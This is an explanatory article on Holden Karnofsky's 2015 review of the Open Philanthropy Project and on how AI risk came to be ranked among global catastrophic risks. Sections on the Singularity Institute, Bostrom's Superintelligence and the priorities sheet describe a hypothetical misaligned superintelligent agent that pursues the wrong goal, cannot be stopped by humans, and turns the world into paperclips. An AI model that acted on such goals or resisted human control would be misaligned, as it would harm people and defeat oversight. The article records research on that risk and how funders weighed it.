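# Holden Karnofsky's review "Open Philanthropy Project: Progress in 2014 and Plans for 2015" and the ranking of AI risk

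## What was the review, and what did it report?

On 12 March 2015, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted *Open Philanthropy Project: Progress in 2014 and Plans for 2015* on the GiveWell blog. The project was a joint effort by GiveWell and a private foundation, Good Ventures, to work out which problems a very large donor should take on. Karnofsky's review compared a year's work with the goals GiveWell had published twelve months before. He reported that work on U.S. policy and global catastrophic risks was moving from research to grants and hires, and that work on science and global health had fallen behind. The review does not mention risks from artificial intelligence, which became a major priority of the project in 2016.

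The review is short and is the fourth of six posts in GiveWell's annual self-assessment. Karnofsky referred readers to two other posts from the same week for detail, one on each of the project's main categories. The post on risks, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update: Global catastrophic risks*, is the review's companion post and differs from it on some important points.

### From GiveWell Labs to the Open Philanthropy Project

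Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to find charities backed by strong evidence and recommend them to donors of all sizes. By 2011 they found this method confining. GiveWell was turning away charities outside the areas it had chosen in advance, and because it could not predict how much money a recommendation would bring in, it had to favour charities that could use almost any sum. *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky 2011) described a side project without either limit. The project would consider any giving opportunity in any sector, take about a quarter of GiveWell's research time, and start with at least $1 million that donors had pledged before knowing what it would fund.

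The prospect of much larger sums came from Good Ventures. Cari Tuna left the Wall Street Journal in 2010 to plan how she and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, would give away their money, and the couple created the foundation in May 2011 (Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray, *Good Ventures*, 2015). Accounts differ slightly on how GiveWell Labs began. *Our History*, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), traces it to a meeting between the couple and GiveWell, while Karnofsky writes in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017) that GiveWell launched Labs before the partnership began. By December 2014 the couple hoped eventually to give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year and planned to announce their first major focus areas in early 2015, according to The Washington Post's *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*. The review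 came out at about the time that announcement was due.

GiveWell and Good Ventures renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. They wanted a name that belonged to neither partner, and GiveWell wanted some distance between its evidence-backed charity recommendations and a project that was becoming very different. The new name had no legal effect. Karnofsky (2014) called it "only a brand" in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, and everyone who worked on the project was still part of either GiveWell or Good Ventures.

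There were not many of them. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky listed six people who spent more than half their time on the project at the start of 2015:

- Karnofsky and Tuna, who worked on choosing causes and on oversight.
- Alexander Berger and Howie Lempel, who worked mainly on hiring and choosing causes. Lempel had taken over the work on global catastrophic risks during 2014.
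- David Roodman, who wrote in-depth literature reviews.
- Nick Beckstead, a new hire from the Future of Humanity Institute, where he had been studying further risks for the project on contract.

### How the project compared causes

GiveWell first looked for the best charities, and GiveWell Labs began by looking for the best projects. By May 2013, Labs had switched to looking for the best causes. *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2013) defined a cause roughly as a set of problems or opportunities that involve people and organisations likely to deal with one another, and that require overlapping knowledge to evaluate. Criminal justice reform and biosecurity are examples. Staff made the switch because they had found projects hard to assess in isolation. To assess the Cochrane Collaboration, a group they already knew well, they first had to survey who else was funding that kind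 of work. In unfamiliar fields, their opinion of a single project shifted with each new piece of information.

The staff studied causes at two main depths. A shallow investigation took about 20 hours in the simplest cases (climate change took far longer) and gave a basic picture of the problem, the possible responses and the other funders. A medium-depth investigation, which Karnofsky expected to take about three months, involved many more conversations. GiveWell (2013) wanted it to give a fairly representative view of who worked on the issue, who funded that work, and what the main debates were. Neither was meant to settle every question. The staff looked for the information that seemed most likely to change their minds per hour of work, and early on they chose some causes partly because those causes looked easy to learn about.

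They ranked the causes they found on three tests: importance (how much is at stake), crowdedness (how much others already do, with neglected causes scoring well), and tractability (whether money can help). In the sister post on domestic policy, *Open Philanthropy Project Update: U.S. Policy*, Karnofsky (2015) looked for causes that stood out on one test and were competitive on the other two.

Global catastrophic risks fit that pattern. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, a June 2014 post, Berger defined them as risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, ranging from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to the end of industrial civilisation or human extinction. Berger rated the category high on importance, especially for anyone who gives weight to future generations. It also looked uncrowded, since most of the benefit of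 preventing a catastrophe goes to people who are not yet alive and cannot hold today's institutions to account. Tractability was the weak point, because humanity has little practice with such events and a funder would struggle to know whether its money had made any difference. Berger tentatively concluded that the importance of these risks and the lack of crowding outweighed the concerns about tractability.

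### The goal for 2014, and two verdicts on it

Karnofsky judged progress against a plan that GiveWell (2014) published in March 2014. By then, the staff had completed 19 shallow and two medium-depth investigations, and they wanted to start choosing causes. Their top goal for the year was to make "substantial commitments" to causes within U.S. policy and global catastrophic risks. They called this a stretch goal, meaning they had a substantial chance of missing it.

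The review did not fully define a commitment to a cause, but it would involve at least one staff member spending a substantial part of their time on the cause, with a plan to continue for several years, and the project being ready to commit $5–30 million a year. The project expected to manage no more than one to three causes at that level in each of its two categories. Total spending could therefore range from $10 million a year, for one cause per category at the lowest rate, to $180 million, for three per category at the highest.

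Three sub-goals led up to this. First, the staff would make a nearly comprehensive survey of the candidates and explain publicly how they had narrowed the list. Second, they would study the remaining candidates in depth and rank them. Third, they would recruit people to work on the highest-ranked ones.

Karnofsky wrote in the review, "We have not delivered on this goal as initially envisioned." The staff had done many investigations and, at the end of January 2015, had begun shifting most of their energy to finding hires and grants, but they had made no specialised hires. They had also hoped that firm choices would make the project more concrete, and so easier for outsiders to understand and criticise. Karnofsky thought this had happened only in part.

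In the companion post on the same year, GiveWell concluded that it had "fulfilled the spirit" of the goal, about a month late. The sister post on U.S. policy has the same wording. The opening post of the self-assessment is closer to the review. In it, GiveWell wrote that the project had progressed substantially but "came short of our stretch goals".

Both verdicts rest on the same facts, and each has some support in the 2014 plan. The project missed its goal under the definition of a commitment (a person, several years, a sum of money), and by that measure the review is the more accurate account. But in the same plan GiveWell also described the ranking of causes as its top priority for the year, and the ranking existed by March 2015. The kinder verdict holds if the ranking was the main goal and the commitments were a way of acting on it.

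### Why the project stopped committing in advance

Karnofsky attributed the missed goal mostly to a change of mind about committing major time and money to a few causes at the outset. The project would instead keep a longer ranked list of causes and act where a high-priority one coincided with a strong opportunity to make a grant or hire someone.

This reversed an argument Karnofsky had made earlier. In 2013 he had written that a funder may have to commit to a cause before good projects turn up in it, so a lack of projects ready for funding did not prove that a cause had no use for money. He noted that nearly every major foundation worked by cause, and that building relationships and learning from mistakes might take several years. In May 2014, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, he still saw "major gains" in choosing longer-term focus areas.

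Doubts were visible by October. In *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (2014), Karnofsky still hoped to commit to causes by the end of the year, but he wanted more thought about how many commitments a team of that size should make, and how large. Two weeks earlier GiveWell's *Expert philanthropy vs. broad philanthropy* (2014) had set out the case against the usual foundation model, in which each staff member specialises in one cause. The post grants that the model makes a great deal of sense. Learning a field is a fixed cost that pays off across every later grant in it, and following even one grant properly takes a lot of time. The arguments on the other side were these:

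- Grantees will always know more about their work than a funder does. A funder with its own experts may duplicate that knowledge, or push grantees towards its own theory of the problem.
- A few grants may account for most of the good. GiveWell's illustration was that perhaps 10% of grants produce 90% of the impact. On those numbers, if ten grants do 100 units of good, one of them does 90 and the other nine do about one unit each. Finding the big one in a wide field is then worth much more than ranking the small ones precisely in a narrow field.
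- Some of the best opportunities cut across causes, and a funder who knows only two or three fields may be unable to judge them.
- Some fields are so thin that a full-time specialist would have little to fund.

The second argument depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is an assumption. The argument also requires that a generalist can recognise an outstanding grantee from reputation and past work, without deep knowledge of the field. GiveWell accepted that this would be harder, and warned that working with less knowledge of each grant could be "both genuinely risky and psychologically challenging".

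For evidence that this approach could work, the staff looked at the Sandler Foundation, a funder with a small staff and no cause specialists. The Open Philanthropy Project's February 2015 post *Thoughts on the Sandler Foundation* reports that the foundation had no fixed budgets of time or money for any cause. The foundation had the idea for ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, in 2006 and talked to 15 to 20 possible leaders, but it started putting serious time into the plan only when it met Paul Steiger in May 2007. It looked into other ideas for a long time without making a major grant. The staff concluded that a funder that has promised money to a particular cause will find it harder to hold out for something excellent.

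The staff learned about this one foundation largely from its founder and a colleague. They called it "something of a proof of concept" but said they lacked the information to be highly confident in its record. They did not plan to copy it fully, and also intended to try the expert model.

The March 2015 review reported that the staff now sorted causes partly by how much each needed a specialist. Criminal justice reform needed one because it had many possible grantees and involved policy at the state and local as well as federal level. Land use reform had so few people working on it that Karnofsky could not envision enough valuable work for a full-time employee. Among the catastrophic risks, GiveWell thought biosecurity was the best fit for a specialist and most of the others, including AI, were better suited to generalists following several fields at once.

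### The goal for the next six months

In the companion post, GiveWell set a new goal of being "in the late stages" of at least one "big bet" within six months, and defined a big bet as a grant of at least $5 million or a full-time hire. It thought it had a moderate chance of succeeding, and said that if it failed, the project would narrow its list of causes to improve its odds. GiveWell set the same goal for U.S. policy in the sister post.

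In the review Karnofsky hoped to *make* at least one major grant or specialised hire in each category within six months. He called this a stretch goal, gave no dollar threshold, and did not mention narrowing the list. So the review is stricter about completion, since a hire still under negotiation in September would satisfy the companion post and fail the review. It is vaguer about size. Karnofsky gave no reason for the difference, and it may be no more than loose summarising. (A year later he judged that the project had mostly met its 2015 goals.)

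Both versions are much less demanding than the 2014 plan. A single $5 million grant would count as a big bet, whereas under the 2014 plan the project would be ready to spend at least that much on a cause every year.

### Science, global health and the backlog

The record on science was worse. The 2014 plan had been that by the start of 2015, scientific research and foreign aid would reach the stage that policy and catastrophic risks had reached a year earlier. Karnofsky wrote that "we did not deliver on the above goal."

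Karnofsky had worked with six junior scientific advisers, partly to test whether diseases of the global poor, such as malaria and tuberculosis, were short of research money. Many of the scientists the team most wanted to hear from were reluctant to talk, or to be candid about what deserved funding. Policy experts had been easier to consult, since many regard educating the public as part of their job. The team also could not find anyone able to summarise the opportunities across a whole field. Karnofsky had switched to working with individual advisers on particular diseases, and he admitted that he had much less background knowledge than he wanted.

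Karnofsky's main goal for 2015 was to form priorities in science "comparable to where we currently stand" on policy and catastrophic risks. Two months later, GiveWell (2015) explained that a comparable position meant having a ranked list of focus areas, with goals for hiring and grantmaking. To free up time, the project postponed its work on global health and development. Karnofsky thought donors who cared about that area already had outstanding options in GiveWell's top charities, and he was not highly confident that the project would find better ones.

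He also reported that the staff had put investigation ahead of writing, and that their public material was "running well behind" their private work. He aimed only for the gap to be no wider by the end of 2015. GiveWell had published none of the investigations of catastrophic risks it had carried out since June 2014, so outsiders could read the resulting priorities in March 2015 but could not check most of the recent research behind them.

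The last item was the project's separation from GiveWell. Karnofsky planned a fuller website for the project in 2015 and thought it highly likely that the project would become a separate organisation in the long run. According to GiveWell, the shared name caused confusion because people its staff contacted would look up GiveWell online and get the wrong idea of what the project might fund. The legal separation took effect in June 2017.

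### AI in the review

Karnofsky does not name AI risk in the review. The closest he comes is in the passage on science, where he includes computer science and machine learning, along with energy and the social sciences, among the fields that the project had not "even begun exploring". The project was studying the dangers of AI, and this remark does not imply otherwise, because it concerns machine learning as a field of research that a donor might support.

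The omission of AI is weak evidence about how the staff regarded it, because Karnofsky names no other catastrophic risk in the review either, not even biosecurity, the top priority in the category. He discusses the risks as a group and leaves the individual causes to the companion post, where GiveWell named AI among its second priorities, and to the public spreadsheet linked from that post.

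## How did the project investigate catastrophic risks, and AI among them, before the review?

GiveWell based the ranking it published in March 2015 on more than a year of research. The research began with Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a shallow investigation dated February 2014 that the staff called "rather cursory". They relied mainly on conversations with Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. They found a few small organisations that studied such risks as a group, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year, and guessed "with very limited confidence" that new technology was a greater danger than nature.

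By June 2014 the staff had also published shallow investigations of seven specific risks, from asteroids to nuclear weapons. That month, Berger used them to propose which risks the project should work on.

### Natural and human-made risks

Natural disasters added little to Berger's case for working on catastrophic risks. He estimated that natural catastrophes cause perhaps hundreds or thousands of expected deaths a year, which is low for a global problem. He thought the importance of the risks depended instead on how much weight a donor gives to future generations and on new technologies, which could be much more likely to cause a disaster.

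His general argument for worrying less about natural risks starts from the age of *Homo sapiens*, which is several hundred thousand years. If humanity had faced a random 10% chance of extinction in every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 300,000 years, or 30 such periods, would have been 0.9^30, or about 4%. Humanity did survive, so the natural risk is probably lower than 10% per 10,000 years. That rate is only about 0.1% per century, so the argument counts against even a fairly small natural risk.

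Berger noted that "anthropic bias" can make this reasoning suspect. Only a species that has survived can look back at its record, so people would find an unbroken record of survival even if the odds of surviving had been very low. The argument also gives only a rough upper limit on the risk. If the chance of extinction were 1% per 10,000 years, humanity would have had about a 74% chance of lasting 300,000 years, and its record of survival would look the same as in a much safer world. And the argument covers only extinction, while Berger's definition of a catastrophic risk includes the end of industrial civilisation, which is only a few centuries old. Berger conceded that some natural events could be unprecedented too, because the modern world is so interconnected and depends on particular infrastructure.

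The estimates for particular hazards supported the same conclusion. Berger cited a U.S. National Research Council report that put the yearly chance of an asteroid impact causing a "possible global catastrophe" at 1 in 700,000, or about 1 in 7,000 per century. NASA had tracked 93% of the asteroids large enough to do this, and none was on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries. The untracked 7% left a risk of about 1 in 100,000 for the century.

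Estimates of how often large volcanic eruptions occur differed by several orders of magnitude, but Berger understood that eruptions large enough to cause major crop failures came no more than once in 10,000 years, which makes the risk less than 1% per century. He guessed that the remaining risk from asteroids and comets was ten to a hundred times smaller. But volcanoes did poorly on tractability, because nobody could prevent an eruption and scientists had little ability to predict one.

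Human-made risks have no comparable record. Nuclear weapons and biotechnology are only decades old, and Berger suspected that some of the most dangerous technologies did not exist yet. The lack of a record removes one reason for reassurance, but it does not show that the risks are high.

### Three contenders, and a disagreement about the third

Two human-made risks already had substantial donors. Berger's impression was that U.S. philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that attracted more than single-digit millions. That left three leading contenders, in the order in which he would have picked them:

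1. **Biosecurity**, which covers pandemics, bioterrorism, biological weapons and dangerous research. The U.S. government spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but Berger knew of only one U.S. foundation active in the field.
2. **Geoengineering research and governance**, meaning the study of ways to cool the planet deliberately, and of who should decide whether to use them. The staff found about $10 million a year in support worldwide. Berger wanted better information and rules, and did not set out to encourage the use of the technology.
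3. **Artificial intelligence**, on which the staff had done less work and had published no investigation.

Berger thought each of the three carried a risk of extreme harm that was very hard to quantify but might be 1% or more over the next 50 to 100 years. His upper limit for volcanoes was close to that, at just under 1% a century, but the three differed from volcanoes in how bad the worst outcomes could be and in whether anyone could do something about them.

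Berger was not confident that AI belonged on the list. As far as he could tell, most academic AI researchers did not see the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. They were more worried about accidents in crucial systems and AI-enabled crime, which he did not regard as global catastrophes. He stayed interested partly because he had not seen credible AI researchers make a rigorous public case for their lack of concern. He thought funding a rigorous public assessment could be valuable even if it proved them right. If the project took up AI, he expected it to spend less there than on the other two.

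Karnofsky added a note to the same post saying he found the cause more promising than Berger did, "to a fairly substantial degree". He accepted that there were reasons, including expert opinion, to think that little preparation was worth doing yet. But he thought the stakes justified work even if it had a relatively low chance of having any impact. He wanted well-funded, full-time efforts with substantial input from mainstream computer scientists, and did not believe any existed.

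The two men agreed about what most experts thought and had similar ideas about what to fund first, but they disagreed about how much the experts' lack of concern should count. That depended partly on why the experts were unconcerned, and Karnofsky set out two possibilities in his note. Researchers might be inactive out of "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or they might be failing to act even though action had a reasonable chance of helping. He guessed the second, and he hoped to make AI a priority if he was right.

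### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

In 2012, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). But in an earlier post on the GiveWell blog, he had written that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the discussion off.

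In Karnofsky's summary, the Institute argued that people may build a machine vastly more intelligent than themselves within 20 to 100 years. The machine would act to maximise a utility function, a score that ranks possible outcomes, and humans would be unable to stop it. The Institute concluded that someone needs to work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" function, one in harmony with what humans want.

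One of Karnofsky's three main objections was that nobody should trust such a theory without testing it. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design, he thought switching the machine on had a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster. He also thought the scenario was too specific, and saw a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

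The remaining objection was that the Institute had overlooked the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to take it. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the result and the reasoning behind it. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action. Karnofsky believed that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and that a very powerful tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent.

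Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either. This is a fair point against the Institute's research programme, but in making it he concedes that someone might build a dangerous agent, so it does little to show that the risk from AI is small.

Karnofsky also held the Institute's lack of impressive endorsements against it. This had mattered so much to him, he explained in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal document from 2016, because he had assumed that any important topic has a community of qualified experts. If such experts did not endorse the Institute's arguments, he thought, they probably had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to engage. His best guess was that the counterarguments concerned tools and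 agents. The two objections therefore supported each other, and he had not yet tested either against the views of many AI researchers.

### Three computer scientists

Karnofsky began to doubt this picture after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. He got the sense that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's concerns or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss those concerns. The project opened a shallow investigation of AI in January 2014. According to Open Philanthropy's 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the staff already knew the arguments for concern and set out to learn why mainstream computer scientists had engaged with them so little. The staff could informally consult two scientific advisers: Dario Amodei, who was at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI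 lab by the time of the report, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford.

Berger also interviewed three senior professors, and Steinhardt joined him for the first two interviews. Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the least worried. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he ranked the risks from very advanced AI below computer viruses and privacy disputes, and thought they would probably not be a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He thought researchers had few incentives to build an AI that threatened society, but he could imagine a threat arising by accident in the very long run if systems became more active and harder to understand. He thought the questions deserved at least a little attention.

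Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook, disagreed about the timing. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records his view that the case for waiting had weakened over the previous five to ten years, as progress sped up and the money to be made from better AI grew. He attributed his colleagues' silence mainly to the lack of a technical framework for studying the problem, and little of it to justified confidence. The topic also sounded like science fiction, some researchers took talk of risk as an attack on their field, and working on it took time from current projects. Russell suggested gathering about a dozen researchers for a week or two to start building a framework. He was not neutral, since he advised the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

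Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) that he saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves in a runaway chain reaction. One of his reasons was that an assistant program he had worked on in the 2000s filled its disks after about a week. But he also doubted that AI researchers were especially well placed to judge the safety of AI, much as the developers of jet propulsion might not have known whether it would power record-breaking cars or bombers. He said he would be happy to see a foundation pay for meetings on AI safety between computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and economists.

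These interviews only partly supported Karnofsky's guess. Mitchell and Dietterich had reasons for their lack of alarm, so it was not simply a failure to think. But their reasons concerned timing, incentives and the limits of existing systems, and neither man pointed to a body of research that had examined the danger and dismissed it. All three interviewees mentioned the same organised effort, a panel that the main U.S. association of AI researchers had convened a few years earlier. Dietterich, who had sat on it, said it had produced few concrete results.

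### *Superintelligence* and its critics

That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Karnofsky later described its reception as the most dramatic influence on his view of the experts. Bostrom argued that AI might advance very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, producing an extremely powerful agent whose aims conflict with human interests. In one of his simplified examples, an AI that manages a factory aims to make as many paperclips as possible, and turns first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. Such an AI could understand what people want and still do harm, because it pursues the wrong goal.

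Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, it drew praise from public figures, and Russell publicly agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", that of giving AI systems objectives that match human values. Karnofsky got the impression from friends in the field that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

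The staff also looked for the best arguments against concern about AI risk. They treated an online debate at Edge.org, *The Myth of AI*, as broadly representative of these arguments and found its criticisms largely unconvincing. They agreed with Russell that many critics had missed the strongest arguments for concern. For example, some critics discussed conscious machines with hostile emotions, when the worry was a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified objective.

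Karnofsky also noticed that no AI researcher seemed to be using his argument about tools and agents. Two researchers had made related points in GiveWell's interviews. Russell had contrasted agents with "theorem-provers" that only evaluate statements, and thought the latter less dangerous, while Dietterich had said that mainstream researchers mostly built specific tools. But neither offered the distinction as a reason to dismiss the whole problem. Karnofsky was also losing confidence in his argument for technical reasons. As he learned about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, he began to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep learning made him doubt that people would be able to read a system's reasoning, which his idea of a safe tool required.

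The public debate in 2014 was better evidence than the earlier silence, because experts in 2012 might have had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish, whereas by 2014 they had a prominent book to answer. However, the claim that their answers were weak rests on the staff's own judgment, and some of the other evidence came from private conversations with friends. Karnofsky's account also dates from 2016, when the project had already made AI a major priority, but his note in Berger's post shows that he was leaning this way by June 2014.

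None of this had yet raised AI's official standing. In the October 2014 update, Karnofsky named biosecurity and geoengineering as the top contenders, and Lempel was investigating both relatively deeply. AI was one of several "potential contenders" that Lempel was studying, or having others study, in less depth. This ranked AI slightly lower than Berger's list of three had, though that may only have been because the work was unfinished.

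### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The staff learned that the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, was planning a conference on the subject. They then paused the AI investigation, apart from keeping up with major new publications. Lempel and Steinhardt attended the conference for the project in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists sessions on law, economics, the prospects for human-level AI, and whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. Mitchell, Russell and Dietterich took part, along with Bostrom, Elon Musk and the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

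CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) followed on 11 January. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by then, and thousands of other people signed later. The full text is in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily and would probably affect society more and more. They recommended research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and said that useful work could start immediately.

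The letter does not mention superintelligence or human extinction, and it does not call for regulation or a slowdown. Loss of control appears only in an attached document on research priorities, as one issue among many. Mitchell signed the letter, which was consistent with everything he had told GiveWell eleven months earlier.

In the companion post of March 2015, GiveWell called the conference "a major update". It took the letter as fairly clear evidence that a wide variety of relevant experts saw real risks in AI and thought that useful preparatory research was possible. The letter's text supports this if "risks" is read broadly. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2016 that the letter was not a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He had once assumed that strong hidden counterarguments existed, and he based his later conclusion that they did not on everything he knew, including reports from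 the conference. Outsiders could not easily check those reports, because the organisers had excluded the press and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission.

The staff's 2015 report on AI contains a more questionable argument about the letter. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the signatories meant to support research on loss of control. If they did, the staff saw a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, signing without a public disclaimer suggested that they had not engaged with the question, which was also a reason for concern. A signature therefore counts as a reason for concern whatever the signatory believed. The argument is defensible only because the signatories could instead have explained publicly why loss of control was not worth studying, which would have been a reason for less concern.

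### Musk's gift

On 15 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced that Musk would give it $10 million for a worldwide programme of research grants. Most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy, according to CSER (2015). Musk presented the gift as a response to the letter, saying "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). The sum was more than four times the combined annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which the staff had put at about $1.1 million each.

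By early 2015 Karnofsky believed that the value alignment problem was a real risk and that he had misread the experts' silence. He thought no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the problem mixed technical and social questions and did not belong to any one branch of computer science. But he was unsure whether the cause still needed the project's money. Other people might have found the same events persuasive, which would make the cause "no longer promising just as I saw the case for it".

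## Where did AI rank in March 2015, and why?

In March 2015, GiveWell placed AI in the second of five priority levels for the project's work on catastrophic risks. Only biosecurity was in the first. AI shared its level with three other causes, one of which GiveWell considered much less dangerous than AI. AI did not rank higher mainly because GiveWell was unsure how to spend money on it.

### The priorities sheet

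The ranking is in a public spreadsheet, the priorities sheet, which GiveWell linked from the companion post on 11 March, the day before the review. It has 14 rows, one per cause. GiveWell gave nearly every cause a priority number from 1 to 5, a goal, and three short ratings: the level of risk relative to the other causes, the opportunities for a philanthropist to reduce that risk further, and the need for a full-time specialist.

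Other columns describe two bad outcomes for most causes, a "highest-damage scenario" and a less severe "high-damage scenario". GiveWell rated in words how likely each was over the next 100 years. The last column covers work a donor might still fund.

The ratings in the table come from the March 2015 version of the sheet, which GiveWell revised in September. The March version listed write-ups on AI, nuclear weapons and atomically precise manufacturing (using nanoscale machines to build things atom by atom) as forthcoming. GiveWell had published all three by September.

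| Priority | Cause | Relative risk | Opportunities for a funder | Need for a specialist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Biosecurity | High | Relatively strong | Very high |
| 2 | Geoengineering research and governance | Medium-high | Possibly very strong | Medium |
| 2 | Geomagnetic storms | Medium-low | Relatively strong | Very low |
| 2 | Other cross-cutting work | No single rating | Undecided | Low |
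| 2 | Artificial intelligence | High | Highly uncertain | Low |
| 3 | Food security | Medium, highly uncertain | Highly uncertain | Low |
| 3 | Nuclear weapons | Medium-high | Not many left | High |
| 4 | Climate change (other than geoengineering) | Medium-high | Not many left | High |
| 4 | Large volcanic eruptions | Low | Not many left | Low but uncertain |
| 4 | Atomically precise manufacturing | Medium | Not aware of many | Not rated |
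| 5 | Near-Earth asteroids | Low | Moderate | Not rated |
| 5 | Antibiotic resistance | Low | Relatively strong | Not rated |
| 5 | Disaster shelters | Medium-low, highly uncertain | Not many left | Not rated |
| Undecided | Environmental catastrophe from synthetic biology | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

"Cross-cutting work" means projects that address several risks at once, such as forecasting future risks or improving the governance of new technologies.

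### The AI row

GiveWell rated the risk from AI "High", a rating it gave to only one other cause, biosecurity. The scale is relative, so the rating means that AI looked worse than nearly everything else on the list, not that GiveWell thought an AI catastrophe was likely.

GiveWell called the opportunities "Highly uncertain". A major donor, Musk, had recently entered the field, so GiveWell did not know how much room there was for more funding. It suggested no particular grant and referred readers to a Future of Life Institute web page for possible research agendas.

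GiveWell rated the need for a specialist "Low". According to the sister post on U.S. policy, its main goal for causes that needed a specialist was to hire one. For other causes, the staff would mostly wait for opportunities to come up, and a generalist might look into any that seemed credible.

GiveWell's goal for AI was "Monitoring cause; unsure of crowdedness", a weaker plan than it had for the other causes at the same level. For geoengineering, it wanted to make grants to build up the field, preferably major ones. For geomagnetic storms, it might fund research on the electrical grid, and for cross-cutting work, it was evaluating specific grants. GiveWell also intended only to monitor nuclear weapons and volcanic eruptions, which were at levels 3 and 4. AI's priority number therefore overstates what GiveWell planned to do about it. In September, GiveWell wrote that in March it "hadn't determined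 how to prioritize this cause".

The highest-damage scenario for AI was an "extremely powerful artificial-intelligence agent with misaligned values", the main danger in Bostrom's book. GiveWell rated its likelihood "Highly uncertain but plausible". In the other scenario, which GiveWell rated "Highly uncertain but quite plausible", somebody would use extremely powerful AI to disrupt geopolitics. This could happen even if the AI did what its owners wanted. Open Philanthropy later gave weapons and social control as examples of such misuse. GiveWell apparently thought misuse was more likely than a misaligned agent but would do less damage.

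The row had no link to any published research on AI. Biosecurity, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms all had one.

### Danger was only part of the ranking

Geomagnetic storms are the clearest evidence that GiveWell was not ranking causes by danger alone. In GiveWell's *Geomagnetic storms*, Roodman explained that eruptions on the sun throw magnetically charged matter towards the Earth, where it can disturb the planet's magnetic field. He had not heard of the risk until Lempel asked him to investigate it in autumn 2014. The fear was that a severe storm could black out a continent for a long time, and that war or other major instability could follow.

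GiveWell rated the risk from geomagnetic storms "Medium-low", three steps below AI, but still put the two causes at the same level. It rated storms higher than AI on funding opportunities. A funder could support research, spare transformers, a hardened grid, or plans to unplug equipment when forecasters predict a storm.

By contrast, GiveWell rated the risk from nuclear weapons "Medium-high" but placed the cause at level 3, because it saw few suitable opportunities that other funders had not already taken. Policy work outside the United States was one possible gap because it had little funding, but GiveWell expected it to be very difficult. Some experts also thought that advocacy within the United States was short of money. Climate change had the same three ratings but ranked one level lower, with most of the possible work already highly funded.

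The level of risk still affected the ranking. Food security had the same ratings as AI for opportunities and need for a specialist, but it had a lower risk rating and ranked one level below AI. Antibiotic resistance had the same opportunities rating as geomagnetic storms and a risk rating only one step lower, yet it ranked three levels below them.

The companion post helps explain this pattern. GiveWell gave lower priority to a cause if a massive global disruption was highly unlikely within a century, or if it had found less work that was both useful and not already being done. A large risk therefore could not make up for a lack of work to fund.

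Even this does not explain every ranking. Asteroids were rated the same as volcanoes on risk and higher on opportunities, but were ranked a level lower. GiveWell published no formula for the rankings. The staff may have ranked asteroids lower partly because they were fairly certain that a very large impact was extremely unlikely, and were less certain about eruptions.

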